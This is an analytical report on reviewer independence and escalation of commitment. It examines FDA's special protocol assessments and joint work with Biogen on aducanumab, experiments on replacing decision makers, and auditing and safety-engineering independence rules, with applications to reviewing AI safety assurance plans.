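The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, provides real cases, whereas the auditors who predicted Tim's behaviour were judging an imaginary company. FDA staff often advise a company on how to test a drug and later judge the results. A company can also ask FDA to agree in writing to a trial's design before the trial starts. In 2019 and 2020, FDA staff went further and worked with Biogen to reanalyse two Alzheimer's drug trials that the company had already stopped.

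### Agreeing on a trial in advance

Congress wrote special protocol assessment into law in 1997. Under this process, a company asks FDA to agree that a planned trial's design is good enough to support approval of a drug. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), guidance for companies, each request should contain one complete protocol. The protocol describes who will take part, which doses they will get, what outcome the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it, including how they will handle missing data. The company also sends specific questions and justifies any unusual choices.

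FDA aims to answer within 45 days, or later if it needs outside advice. The two sides can fix small problems in the meantime, so the reviewers may influence the design. For animal studies of whether a drug causes cancer, FDA may propose its own doses and design, which count as agreed if the company adopts them. If the two sides can't agree, the company may still run its trial at its own risk.

An agreement covers only the critical features of the design. It does not settle whether one trial is enough, and FDA can still refuse to approve the drug after seeing the results. By agreeing, FDA mostly gives up the freedom to say later that the plan was inadequate.

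Once the trial has begun, the agreement can change only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides that a serious scientific problem has come to light since then, one that FDA must settle to judge whether the drug is safe or works. For example, new data might suggest that the agreed outcome measure means little to patients, or FDA might learn that the company's request omitted relevant facts. FDA is also no longer bound if the company departs from the protocol in a way that matters.

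The exception depends on when somebody identifies a problem. FDA accepts that a better understanding of existing knowledge can be enough to invoke it, so a reviewer who finds a flaw that was there all along can still withdraw. A weakness that FDA knew about and accepted at the time presumably would not qualify.

Before withdrawing from an agreement, the division director must give the company written reasons and offer a meeting. After the withdrawal, the company can have another meeting and then appeal. These steps protect companies that have spent years on a trial, but they also make withdrawal more work for the reviewer. Senior managers can step in, but the decision normally belongs to the head of the division that made the agreement, who may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

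FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements up to 2016 and withdrew less than 1% of them. FDA attributes the low rate to its careful reviewing, but reluctance to withdraw or pressure from industry would also keep the number low. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that every withdrawal makes the process less valuable, particularly if the trial is nearly finished. Judging whether FDA withdraws too rarely would require knowing how many agreed designs turned out to be unsound. Still, the process shows that a regulator can make a binding agreement and keep a legal way out, and written conditions for withdrawal could be useful to other reviewers too.

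### Two identical trials with different results

FDA's work with Biogen concerned aducanumab, an antibody that removes clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Many researchers believe these clumps contribute to Alzheimer's disease. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, 2022), a report by congressional staff, describes two large trials, 301 and 302, that Biogen began in 2015. The trials had the same design, each comparing a low and a high dose with a placebo. An interim analysis indicated that neither trial was likely to show a benefit, so Biogen stopped both in March 2019.

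The interim analysis had used data from about half of the patients, and more data had come in before the trials stopped. With the later data included, patients on the high dose in trial 302 declined 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale than patients on the placebo. In trial 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

In May 2019, Billy Dunn, who ran FDA's neurology division and later its Office of Neuroscience, discussed the results with Biogen's head of research at a conference. At a formal meeting on June 14, FDA laid out five possible conclusions:

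1. The drug does not work.
2. Trial 302 shows that it works and trial 301 supports this, so it deserves full approval.
3. Trial 302 shows that it works and there is a good reason to dismiss trial 301, so it deserves full approval.
4. The drug deserves accelerated approval because it removes amyloid.
5. Biogen needs to run another trial.

Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious diseases. The company has to show an effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

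FDA and Biogen agreed to work out together which conclusion the data supported. *Aduhelm Investigation Food and Drug Administration Selected Investigation Documents* (House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, 2022) includes minutes of their first working meeting, on July 2. FDA and Biogen set up a joint leadership team that would talk twice a week, and the first task was to estimate how the trials would have ended if Biogen had let them finish. According to the minutes, the team should be scientifically rigorous and open-minded, and should feel proud to be driving the work forward. Tristan Massie, a statistician who later opposed approval, was one of the three FDA members of the leadership team.

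The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the next year. The true number is unknown because FDA did not keep complete records, and Biogen wrote up many of the joint meetings.

In September 2019, Massie told other FDA statisticians at a meeting that the evidence did not show that the drug worked. The clinical team reviewing the drug did not attend. In October, nine months before Biogen completed its application, FDA told the company that the evidence pointed towards full approval. Around the same time, the joint work turned to explaining why trial 301 had failed, and the statisticians stopped taking part. Massie later told FDA's internal investigators that the neurology team had said it no longer needed the statisticians, but the clinical reviewer thought the statisticians had been uncomfortable with this type of analysis.

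### The briefing document, the votes and the approval

FDA put the evidence to an advisory committee of outside experts on November 6, 2020. FDA and the applicant usually write separate briefing documents for such a meeting, but FDA and Biogen wrote one together. FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. In October, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph FDA had drafted for its own response into the preceding Biogen section, so the committee read FDA's words as if they were Biogen's.

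The statisticians first saw the joint document two or three days before their comments were due. Their dissenting review became the last appendix, starting on page 246.

The committee was not persuaded. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025), by the inspector general of the US health department, lists the votes:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
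| Does trial 302, viewed on its own, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can trial 302 be the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In March and April 2021, a council of senior FDA officials heard both sides of the internal dispute. The clinical team argued that trial 301 had failed partly because its patients received too little of the drug. Both trials at first gave carriers of a gene variant a lower dose for safety. Biogen later allowed these patients the full high dose, but by then trial 301 had enrolled more of its patients than the other trial had, so fewer of them got a full course. The clinical team also noted that the high-dose group in trial 301 happened to include four patients whose disease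 progressed unusually fast.

The statisticians replied that leaving out three of these four patients did not change the result. After the dosing change, patients on the low dose in trial 302 had done better than those on the high dose, which is hard to explain if the drug's benefit depends on a larger dose. People without the gene variant had been eligible for the full dose all along, yet they generally benefited less than carriers. The statisticians also found little or no relationship between how much amyloid a patient lost and how the patient fared. FDA's clinical pharmacologists answered that a relationship can be strong across groups even when it is hard to see in individuals.

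Most of the council thought the evidence fell short of the standard for full approval and recommended a third trial. One senior official suggested accelerated approval, but the council did not discuss it. Less than three weeks later, on April 26, the heads of FDA's drug, biologics and cancer centres supported accelerated approval, while the head of biostatistics opposed any approval. FDA approved the drug on June 7, on the grounds that it removed amyloid.

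This was a surprise, because Dunn had told the advisory committee that FDA was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. FDA had also concluded in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. Three members of the committee resigned. According to Alzforum, seven members wrote that nobody had told them accelerated approval was an option. FDA told the House committees that it had relied on data from three drug programmes, not all of which were available when the advisory committee met.

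### Did the joint work make FDA lenient?

A year of joint analysis may have made FDA's neurologists unwilling to conclude that the drug had failed. If so, the people who did most of that work should have been the most favourable to the drug.

| FDA staff | Part in the joint work | Position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical lead in the neuroscience office | Belonged to the office that led FDA's side | Full approval |
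| Clinical pharmacologists | Not at the first working meeting, but analysed the data for the review | Full approval |
| Billy Dunn | Oversaw FDA's side | Accelerated approval |
| Statisticians | Took part until about October 2019 | No approval |
| Most of the senior council | Not at the first working meeting | Too little evidence for full approval |
| Heads of the drug, biologics and cancer centres | Not at the first working meeting | Accelerated approval |

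The views within the agency partly fit the idea that involvement makes reviewers more favourable. The neuroscience office was more favourable than most of the council, whose members had been less involved. But Massie helped to lead the joint work in its first months and still concluded that the evidence was inadequate, while three senior officials with no known part in that work supported accelerated approval. They may have picked up some of the neuroscience office's enthusiasm from its recommendation, as team members did from their manager's in the experiment by Angelovski and colleagues.

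The statisticians had helped to study whether stopping early had made the data unusable, and they agreed that it had not. They objected most strongly to the explanations of trial 301, which had been developed without them. Both teams therefore trusted the analyses they had worked on. However, statisticians tend to distrust explanations devised after the results are known, so Massie might have objected just as strongly if he had attended every meeting.

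The timing counts against commitment as the main cause. FDA's internal review records that at the meeting of June 14, 2019, before the joint work began, the neuroscience team already found trial 302 exceptionally persuasive, provided the early stop had not distorted it. The review also records that Dunn thought the trial might be "a home run". Public Citizen (2021), a consumer group that wanted an investigation, quoted a press report in which an unnamed former Biogen employee said FDA was always going to find a way to approve the drug. This is only an allegation, but it also suggests that FDA's enthusiasm came first. The joint work might still have strengthened that enthusiasm or made it harder to abandon.

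FDA denies that the collaboration was improper. It told Fortune (2022) that frequent contact with companies is part of its job. The internal review, which FDA finished a week before the approval, found the contacts appropriate because Alzheimer's patients badly needed a treatment and the data were unusually hard to interpret. It also noted that the original five conclusions included the possibility that the drug didn't work. But it called the joint briefing document inappropriate when FDA's own reviewers disagreed. The review is weaker evidence because FDA's Office of Medical Policy conducted it, and the head of that office had supported accelerated approval a month earlier.

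The internal review blamed the late discovery of the dispute on a rushed timetable and confusion about the statisticians' role. Dunn's office expected the statisticians to concentrate on trial 302, but they thought they should judge all the evidence. That confusion could have hidden their objections even if nobody was attached to the drug.

Demand from patients is another plausible explanation for the approval. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's disease, and existing drugs treated only its symptoms. HHS OIG found that the heads of the drug centre and its Office of New Drugs based their support partly on this need, including what patients had said about it. The official who raised accelerated approval at the council argued that patients with an irreversible disease would accept some uncertainty. Someone could hold that view without having worked on the analysis or overrating it.

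The switch to accelerated approval lowered the standard of evidence just after the argument for full approval had failed, as one would expect if officials were determined to approve the drug. But accelerated approval had been on FDA's list since June 2019, and officials who doubted the clinical benefit could reasonably think that the drug met the lower standard. Later evidence gave some support to the idea that removing amyloid helps. FDA gave full approval to two other drugs that remove amyloid: lecanemab in 2023, after a trial confirmed that it benefited patients, and donanemab in 2024. Biogen stopped selling aducanumab in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial, so that trial never settled whether the statisticians were right.

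### One case among many drugs

The aducanumab case shows that reviewers can work so closely with a company that outsiders cannot tell whose argument they are reading, and that a dissenting colleague can drop out of the work. It can't show how often this happens or how much it changes verdicts. Nobody knows what the neuroscience office would have recommended if Biogen had done the analysis alone. The council and the advisory committee are imperfect comparisons because neither considered whether the drug deserved accelerated approval.

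Even the neuroscience office's support for approval is weak evidence of commitment, since most competing explanations also predict it. Suppose the office had a 90% chance of supporting approval if it was committed to the joint work, and an 80% chance if it had simply liked the data from the beginning. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of commitment only from 50% to 53%.

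Investigators also chose this case because it was controversial. HHS OIG compared it with 23 other accelerated approvals and found similar concerns about two of them. Investigators had picked these three drugs and seven others because interviewees had named them as worrying. None of the 14 drugs they picked at random raised such concerns. But the sample contained only drugs that FDA had approved, so it can't show how often FDA staff help a company with an analysis and then reject the drug. HHS OIG also did not judge whether the approvals were scientifically correct.

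One of the other two drugs, eteplirsen, is a counterexample. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. FDA's reviewers asked for further analyses, and FDA helped the company redo some of them. The files record 18 meetings with the company, the most for any drug in the sample. The review team still concluded that FDA should not approve the drug. The head of FDA's drug centre overruled them, citing the lack of treatments and the risk that the company would run out of money for research. The reviewers' side complained that he had become too involved early on and had made clear that he would approve the drug whatever they found. FDA's commissioner considered his involvement appropriate.

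The eteplirsen decision also influenced later ones. A reviewer of another drug for the same disease doubted that its effect met the standard but felt bound by FDA's earlier approvals, including eteplirsen's. Reviewers may therefore accept an inadequate argument because their institution has accepted a similar one before, even if they had no part in that decision. If a government institute approved one safety case based on a weak template, its reviewers could feel bound to approve the next.

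Public Citizen (2020) proposed that when FDA staff work this closely with a company, other staff should review the application. In the aducanumab case, this would have removed the neuroscience team's stake in the joint analysis, but the heads of the three centres might still have approved the drug.

HHS OIG suggested a different safeguard, a council of senior officials to advise on accelerated approvals in certain circumstances, such as when FDA's reviewers disagree. FDA objected partly because officials who had advised on a drug might be unable to hear the company's appeal if FDA later tried to withdraw the drug's approval. By law, the commissioner can delegate such an appeal only to someone who had no part in the proposed withdrawal. HHS OIG closed the recommendation in May 2026, although FDA had not adopted it.

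## Whether a fresh reviewer judges a failing plan differently

Public Citizen's proposal that other FDA staff take over the review is also the usual advice for preventing escalation of commitment. In 1987, Staw and Ross advised companies to replace managers mid-project or to have different people make the first and later decisions. If people persist with a failing plan because they chose it, someone who did not choose it should find it easier to stop.

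The advice depends on the responsibility effect. Białek and colleagues found no such effect, but *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* found partial support for it. Even if the effect is real, a replacement reviewer may have other reasons to go along with a bad plan, or may see what is wrong and keep quiet.

### Changing the person who decides

Most of the research behind this advice used students, so Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, ran an experiment with 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with some managerial experience. In a scenario that the firm's management helped write, participants imagined running one of the firm's divisions, which had set aside $100,000 six months earlier to win a $1 million sale. The division had spent $60,000, and the client now seemed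 likely to buy from a competitor. Participants could stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting everything back. Continuing was the worse bet, with an average loss of $80,000.

The experimenters told half of the participants that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half that a predecessor had. Some participants also read that the decision to spend the money showed good judgement, and others that it showed poor judgement and could be viewed as a disaster. Staw and Ross had recommended the reassuring feedback, on the theory that managers are freer to stop if stopping will not ruin their reputation.

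| Share who continued | Told the judgement was good | Told the judgement was poor |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the spending | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Inherited it | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Half of the managers who had authorised the spending continued it, compared with 45% of those who had inherited it, so changing the person made almost no difference overall. It helped only when the feedback was reassuring. In that case, 68% of the original managers continued, compared with 39% of their successors, a gap that is unlikely to be chance (*p* is about 0.03 on a simple comparison of the two shares). After harsh feedback, the original managers were less likely to continue than their successors, but that gap could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.14).

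The feedback clearly affected the people who felt responsible. The paper gives the wrong degrees of freedom for the comparison between 68% and 31%, and correcting them makes the evidence stronger than reported, at about *p* = 0.005. The wording of the options also changed with the feedback, from "save the remaining $40,000" to "accept a loss of $60,000". People usually gamble more when a choice is described as a loss, but the responsible managers gambled less, so the wording probably doesn't explain their behaviour. They also rated further spending as riskier after harsh feedback, which may be why they stopped.

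Dunegan and colleagues concluded that companies should keep the original decision makers and present disappointing results to them in harsh terms. Responses from 29 people who had only imagined authorising the money are weak evidence for this advice. A reviewer who has spent months defending a plan might argue against harsh criticism of it.

In this experiment, the people who received reassuring feedback about their original decision were the most likely to persist. This result is more useful because colleagues will often give a co-author similar reassurance, saying that the plan was sensible when everyone agreed to it. They will often be right, as with the inability arguments that reviewers accepted in 2024. A colleague could avoid the problem by discussing the plan's present faults without judging the original decision.

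*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* provides better support for changing the person, because its participants played a poker-like game for real money and the researchers could calculate the value of each decision. In two of its three experiments, a computer made some of the first decisions, either at random or by picking the option with the higher expected value. Participants were more likely to keep investing after making the first decision themselves than after either kind of computer decision, even when they knew that the computer had made the best possible start. Their decisions also had a lower expected value when they had made the first one themselves.

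This experiment suggests that inheritors decided better than choosers, whereas most escalation experiments can show only that the two behave differently. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for participants' preferences, but Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, had found that preference explained all of it. Someone who takes over from a computer has no colleague to embarrass, so the game may overstate how well the remedy would work in an office.

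Banks provide evidence from real decisions. A bank that begins to doubt a borrower sets money aside for the possible loss (a provision), and it writes the loan off when it gives up hope of repayment. Both steps involve admitting that somebody made a bad loan. *Escalation at the credit window* followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions and write-offs. But neither predicted turnover, which counts against the idea that bad loans were simply getting executives fired.

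New executives have another reason to write off loans, though. If a bank admits losses in new executives' first few months, the losses look like the predecessor's fault and make later results look better. The newcomers may have seen the loans more clearly, or they may have been too eager to call them bad. We can't tell which without knowing how many of the doubtful loans borrowers eventually repaid. A fresh reviewer has a milder form of the same motive, since finding fault with an inherited plan carries little risk and can look like diligence.

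It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, tested the remedy directly in two experiments. FORRT records that the first found no evidence of "temporal stability", which presumably means that a new decision maker's advantage did not persist. That would make sense, because a replacement who decides to continue now has their own choice to justify. For example, a reviewer who inherits a plan in March and approves it is no longer fresh when the developer returns with worse results in September.

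### Successors who feel connected to the author

Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) suspected in *Vicarious Entrapment* that people would try to justify someone else's decision if they felt connected to that person. They mention Lyndon Johnson, who inherited 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy and had 537,000 there near the end of his presidency. Many other pressures affected that war, but Johnson had been Kennedy's vice-president, so he was hardly a fresh reviewer of Kennedy's policy.

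Their first experiment used Staw's story about a company with two divisions. The 55 students learned that an earlier participant, BG, had put $5 million into the consumer division, which then did worse than the other division. Half of them had to imagine what BG was thinking and feeling when he chose, and half had to stay objective. Each student then divided another $10 million between the divisions. Those who had imagined BG's point of view gave the consumer division 0.58 standard deviations more than those who had stayed objective.

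The instruction to be objective might have produced this difference by making the comparison group unusually strict, so the comparison group in the second experiment received no such instruction. The 54 students saw a photograph of a young man, NS, and wrote about a typical day in his life. Half were told to write as if they were seeing the world through his eyes. All the students then read that NS had hired Ken Arnold, whose first big project had run late and over budget. They took over as Arnold's manager and set his pay rise and extra holiday. Those who had written from NS's point of view were more generous, by 0.59 standard deviations.

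In the third experiment, 33 economics students wrote about a time when they had worked either with other people or alone, then read Staw's story. Those who had written about working with others gave the failing division 0.96 standard deviations more money than those who had written about working alone, although they knew nothing about the person who had chosen it. They also felt worse about themselves after seeing the bad results (3.00 compared with 3.67 on a five-point scale), and this accounted for part of the difference in investment.

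All these samples are small. In the first experiment, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.1 standard deviations. Even if the true effects were as large as reported, three experiments of this size would all produce significant results only about a quarter of the time. The third result is the hardest to believe, because a short writing exercise about teamwork seems unlikely to make people feel ashamed of a stranger's investment.

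The first two results are easier to believe because Angelovski and colleagues also found that team members adopted their manager's preference. But Gunia and colleagues had no group that made the original decision, so they could not show that a connected successor judges as badly as the original decision-maker. A fresh reviewer who sympathises with the plan's authors may still be stricter than they would have been.

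Taking the authors' perspective is a normal part of a reviewer's job. A careful reader of a safety argument tries to work out why the authors chose a test and what they thought it would show, partly to be fair and partly because the document makes little sense otherwise. If the experiments are right, this habit has a drawback, though it would be hard to avoid altogether.

### Noticing a problem and reporting it

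A fresh reviewer notices different things depending on the task they are given. *Is a fresh pair of eyes always better?* (Loh, Coyte and Cheng, 2019) describes an experiment by Kadous and Sedor (2004) in which external consultants recommended stopping a failing project only if they had been asked to decide whether it should continue. Consultants without that task were worse at identifying and remembering the information that showed the project was in trouble.

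These consultants had no stake in the project, so commitment can't explain what they missed. They resemble a reviewer who is asked only to check whether the developer carried out the plan, and who could do so without considering whether the tests were the right ones. The choice of question mattered in the QNX case too.

Loh and colleagues then studied whether reviewers who know about a problem will report it. Participants played a consultant reviewing a prominent project that was doing badly. The project's own staff had said informally that its problems would probably never go away, but its manager had decided to continue. Some participants played internal consultants from elsewhere in the same company, and others played consultants from an outside firm. Top management asked some to check only whether the project had followed procedures, and asked the rest to pass on any concerns as well.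 Participants then said whether they agreed with the manager and whether they would take their concerns to top management.

Internal consultants were less willing than external ones to take their concerns to the top of the organization. When management explicitly asked for concerns, the internal consultants became even less willing to report them and less likely to disagree with the manager. The request made no difference to the external consultants.

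Loh and colleagues use loyalty to explain the seemingly odd result that people said less when asked for their concerns. An internal consultant who is only checking procedures can mention a worry in passing, but one whose task is to report worries has to choose between doing that task and being loyal to a colleague. Agreeing with the manager removes the conflict. Employees might also expect trouble from a colleague whose project they had criticised to the company's leaders. Either way, internal consultants were reluctant even though they had played no part in starting or running the project.

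This changes how to read the study of Tim, the auditor whom other auditors expected to hide a fault. Some of his supposed reluctance may have come from working for the company, so replacing him with a colleague, who would have the same problem, might recover only part of the lost candour. The comparison between the two versions of Tim still isolates something about his involvement, because he was an employee in both.

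Differences in design may explain why an explicit task made external consultants more useful in Kadous and Sedor's study but not in Loh and colleagues'. Kadous and Sedor's consultants had to decide whether the project should go on, while Loh and colleagues asked theirs only to pass on concerns. Loh and colleagues also described the project's troubles and mentioned the staff's doubts, which left much less to discover. A specific question probably helps most when the problem is hard to see.

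Participants in Loh and colleagues' experiment were role-playing, so their loyalty to the project manager was imaginary. Real colleagues would presumably feel more loyalty, although real consultants also have professional duties and might worry about being blamed for staying silent. An embedded AI evaluator is hard to place in either group, because the evaluator has a different employer from the people who wrote the plan but sees them every day and depends on their help.

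### What people do when they expect a replacement

In many organisations, a fresh reviewer arrives only after the people in charge report a problem, so they may avoid reporting one. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that bank lenders avoided downgrading a borrower when the downgrade would bring other people into the decision. A lender could keep control of a loan by continuing to describe the borrower as sound.

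The same thing could happen if a co-author reviewer has to decide when a plan needs a second opinion. Suppose a co-author working alone would reject half of the inadequate plans. Under a new rule, the co-author approves plans that seem sound and refers doubtful ones to a fresh reviewer, who rejects 80% of the inadequate plans they receive. The rule catches more inadequate plans only if the co-author refers more than 62.5% of them. That may be achievable, since admitting to a doubt is easier than rejecting a plan, but the fresh reviewer can't catch problems in plans the co-author doesn't refer. Sending plans to a fresh reviewer on a fixed date, or choosing them at random, avoids this problem.

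Developers may also change their behaviour when they know somebody new will judge the results. The American Accounting Association's *Does changing decision-makers in midstream inhibit initial cost underestimates for capital projects?* describes an experiment in which Brüggen and Luft (2016) had 84 business students play subordinates and superiors. In each of seven rounds, two subordinates competed for funding by telling a superior what their projects would cost. The true cost was between 70 and 90 experimental dollars, and the subordinates had private information about it. Halfway through the round, everyone learned the chosen project's actual cost, and a superior decided whether to keep funding it. Half of the subordinates knew the same superior would make this second decision, and the other half knew a different one would.

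Subordinates who expected a new superior understated their costs by 5.22 dollars on average, compared with 3.66 for those who expected to keep the same one. The gap appeared in every round but was largest in the fourth (3.07) and smallest in the last (0.67), so it might shrink further with experience. Brüggen and Luft suggest that subordinates who doubted that a stranger would keep funding them had less to gain from an honest forecast, and concentrated on winning the first decision. The new superiors were more sceptical, as the usual advice predicts, but they also had more overruns to deal with.

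This probably does not carry over to safety reviews. The subordinates had to beat a rival to get any money, whereas a developer agreeing on an assurance plan usually has no rival for the reviewer's approval. The developer most needs a favourable verdict at the end. If a new reviewer will give that verdict, hiding a weakness from the first may only delay its discovery. The experiment is a closer match when early approval is itself valuable, such as when it lets a company begin an expensive training run or announce a release date. A developer in that position might understate a model's expected abilities to get a cheap plan accepted, and leave the consequences for the second review.

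Bringing in a fresh reviewer also takes time and money. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* cites the resources required as one reason to look for alternatives to outside oversight and divided responsibility. A developer that has already spent months educating one reviewer may object to educating another.

### When the original decision maker does better

In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) found an exception, involving real options, to the usual assumption that the person who made the first decision will be the worst judge of how it turned out. Real options are investments that buy the right to make a later decision. For example, a company might build a pilot plant to see how it performs before deciding whether to build a full-sized one.

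In several studies, some people received the information for the first decision in this form. When bad news came, those who had been involved in that decision saw the news as more negative and more important, and they persisted less. Boulding and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep the same decision maker in such cases.

One plausible reason is that stopping no longer contradicts the first decision. Someone who paid for a pilot plant to find out whether the process works can abandon it after a bad result and still think the pilot was a good idea, whereas someone who approved a factory without a pilot has to admit a mistake. The person who set up the options also knows which result was meant to decide whether to continue, while a newcomer sees one disappointing figure among many.

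An assurance plan could have a similar structure. A developer and reviewer could agree to run two of six tests, then decide whether the other four are still worth running or the whole argument needs replacing, instead of agreeing at the outset that the six tests will show a model to be safe. A co-author who abandoned the argument after the second test would still be following the plan. FDA's written conditions for leaving an agreed trial design serve a related purpose, although they deal more with unexpected problems than with planned decisions.

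This works only for bad news that somebody anticipated, so it does not help with hazards missing from the plan. The subjects in these studies were also making decisions about investments rather than assurance plans. Boulding and colleagues' result has to be weighed against the findings from the poker-like game, in which people did worse when they had made the first decision themselves.

### Conditions under which a fresh reviewer helps

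These experiments suggest that whoever appoints a fresh reviewer should look first for someone with no tie to the people who wrote the plan. The evidence is better for employment ties, which Loh and colleagues varied directly, than for sympathy, which Gunia and colleagues studied in very small samples. A colleague from another department is the easiest replacement to find but probably the least useful. If the candidate comes from outside the company, the appointing body could check whether they have worked with the plan's writers before and whether either side expects to work with the other again.

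AI evaluation is such a small field that a strict rule against reviewers with ties to a plan's authors might exclude most people who understand the tests. Specialists from another industry would have fewer friends among the authors but might take weeks to learn what the results mean. It may be better to appoint a competent reviewer with a distant tie, and disclose it publicly, than a stranger who cannot follow the argument.

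The plan's authors should also not brief the reviewer before the reviewer has considered the system independently. None of these experiments tested a briefing, so this is an inference from the effects of taking someone's perspective and of starting with favourable beliefs. Delaying contact would lose less than banning it, because the reviewer could still learn what the authors know about the plan's weak points. The reviewer could read a factual description of the system, write down which dangers need testing and what results would be alarming, and only then read the plan and question its authors.

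The reviewer's instructions should ask whether the plan is good enough to support the system's release. This is better than asking whether the developer followed the plan or asking for general comments. Kadous and Sedor's result supports this for outsiders. For insiders, a direct request may backfire, as it did when Loh and colleagues asked internal consultants to pass on concerns. A company that can't find an outsider should not expect firmer instructions to make up for that lack.

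Finally, reviewers should be required to report bad news to somebody who can act on it. In Loh and colleagues' story, a consultant who said nothing had done nothing visibly wrong. If every reviewer must send a signed yes or no to the head of the regulator or the developer's board by a certain date, staying silent is harder, and a reviewer who wants to protect a colleague has to put a false statement in writing. The recipient should not be someone who approved the original plan, because that person would have the same reasons as the plan's co-author to dismiss a fresh reviewer's objection.

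## Rules that keep authors from reviewing their own work, and their results

Auditors of company accounts and assessors of safety-critical equipment have long had rules about who may review whose work. Most of these rules allow a reviewer to comment on a plan but not to make the decisions in it. In auditing, new people also take over on a fixed schedule, so researchers can study thousands of real handovers.

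### The second partner in an audit

The partner who leads an audit has to settle many questions that have no certain answer, such as how large an error must be to matter to investors. The same questions tend to return every year, so a lead partner who accepted a client's optimistic valuation last year would have to admit a mistake to reject it now.

IESBA, the board that writes accountants' international ethics code, says a self-review threat occurs when professionals evaluate or rely on work previously done "by themselves or their firm". By that definition, a partner who did not work on last year's audit can still face the threat if a colleague did. The more detailed rules, however, mostly restrict individuals.

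The main safeguard is the engagement quality review, in which a second partner checks the lead partner's most important judgements before the firm issues its report. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Quality Management 2*, the global standard for these reviews, the second partner can't belong to the audit team. The second partner reads selected documents, questions the team and decides whether its conclusions are appropriate, but doesn't have to collect evidence. The lead partner can't date the report until the review is complete. If the second partner still has concerns, they must tell someone else in the firm that they can't complete the review.

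The American equivalent is *AS 1220*, issued by the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies. The firm may not let the client use the audit report until the second partner approves it, so the report is held up if that partner does not respond. The second partner may not approve the report if he or she knows of a serious failing, such as too little evidence.

A former lead partner has to wait before becoming the reviewing partner on the same audit. The international standard requires a cooling-off period of at least two years, and the American one excludes anyone who led either of the previous two audits. The IAASB explains that the important questions often stay the same from year to year, so a lead partner who became the reviewer right away would be judging his or her own answers. Firms can decide whether other senior people on the audit should wait too.

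This explanation suggests that two years is sometimes too short. If a partner approved a method for valuing a 20-year contract in 2022, the client may still be using it when the partner returns as a reviewer in 2025. But even two years is difficult for small firms. *Engagement quality review for smaller practices*, from the British accountants' body ICAEW, warns that a firm with few qualified partners may run out of candidates, because two partners can no longer swap roles every year. The American standard exempts some small firms, and the international one lets a firm hire an outside reviewer.

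A cooling-off period for AI reviewers should last for a fixed time rather than a number of reviews, because a two-review period would end within two months if a developer released a model every month.

### What the second partner may add to the plan

These rules still allow the second partner to review the audit plan. The IAASB suggests that the partner could examine the overall strategy once the team has finished planning. The PCAOB expects second partners to evaluate the main planning judgements, including the team's assessment of fraud risks. If discussing the plan with the second partner reveals a gap, the team may decide to do more work. But under the PCAOB's standard, the second partner should not make decisions for the team or take over any of its responsibilities. For example, a second partner could tell the team that its checks on customers' unpaid bills seem inadequate, but should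 not choose which customers to contact.

In practice, a team that wants its report approved will probably adopt whatever the second partner hints at. The IAASB recognises that long or badly timed discussions can threaten the second partner's objectivity, and suggests that the team also consult other people in the firm. *How to prevent late-stage engagement quality review surprises*, in the Journal of Accountancy, still recommends inviting the second partner in early, and the PCAOB's staff review *Engagement Quality Review* found that second partners now get involved earlier than they did before AS 1220. A second partner may therefore have accepted the plan months before the final figures arrive. Although the rules stop second partners from writing the plan, they don't stop them from becoming committed to it by approving it.

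These rules would probably have allowed METR's advice on gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI decided which of the 17 recommendations to adopt. An evaluator who prepares the whole evaluation plan, as in Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, is more like a lead partner, so someone else would need to do the second review.

Internal auditors have a simpler rule. The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, presume that auditors lack objectivity if they assess an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An audit department that has advised on an activity can still assess it later, but the head of the department must confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and choose staff accordingly. Under these standards, Tim, the fictional auditor in De Zwaan and colleagues' study, could not have assessed the risk system in the version where he was still helping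 to run it, but he probably could have in the version where he had only written an evaluation report.

### Independence in safety engineering

Safety engineers require reviewers to be more independent of authors when a failure could do more harm. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, has three grades of independence. An independent person took no part in the work being assessed and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation also has its own management and resources. Functions with the lowest safety requirements usually need only an independent person, while those with the highest need an independent organisation. For functions in between, a novel or complex design is a reason to choose the more independent assessor.

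ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has a similar scale. It runs from a different person, through a different team with a different immediate boss, to a department or organisation independent of the people who decide whether to release the product.

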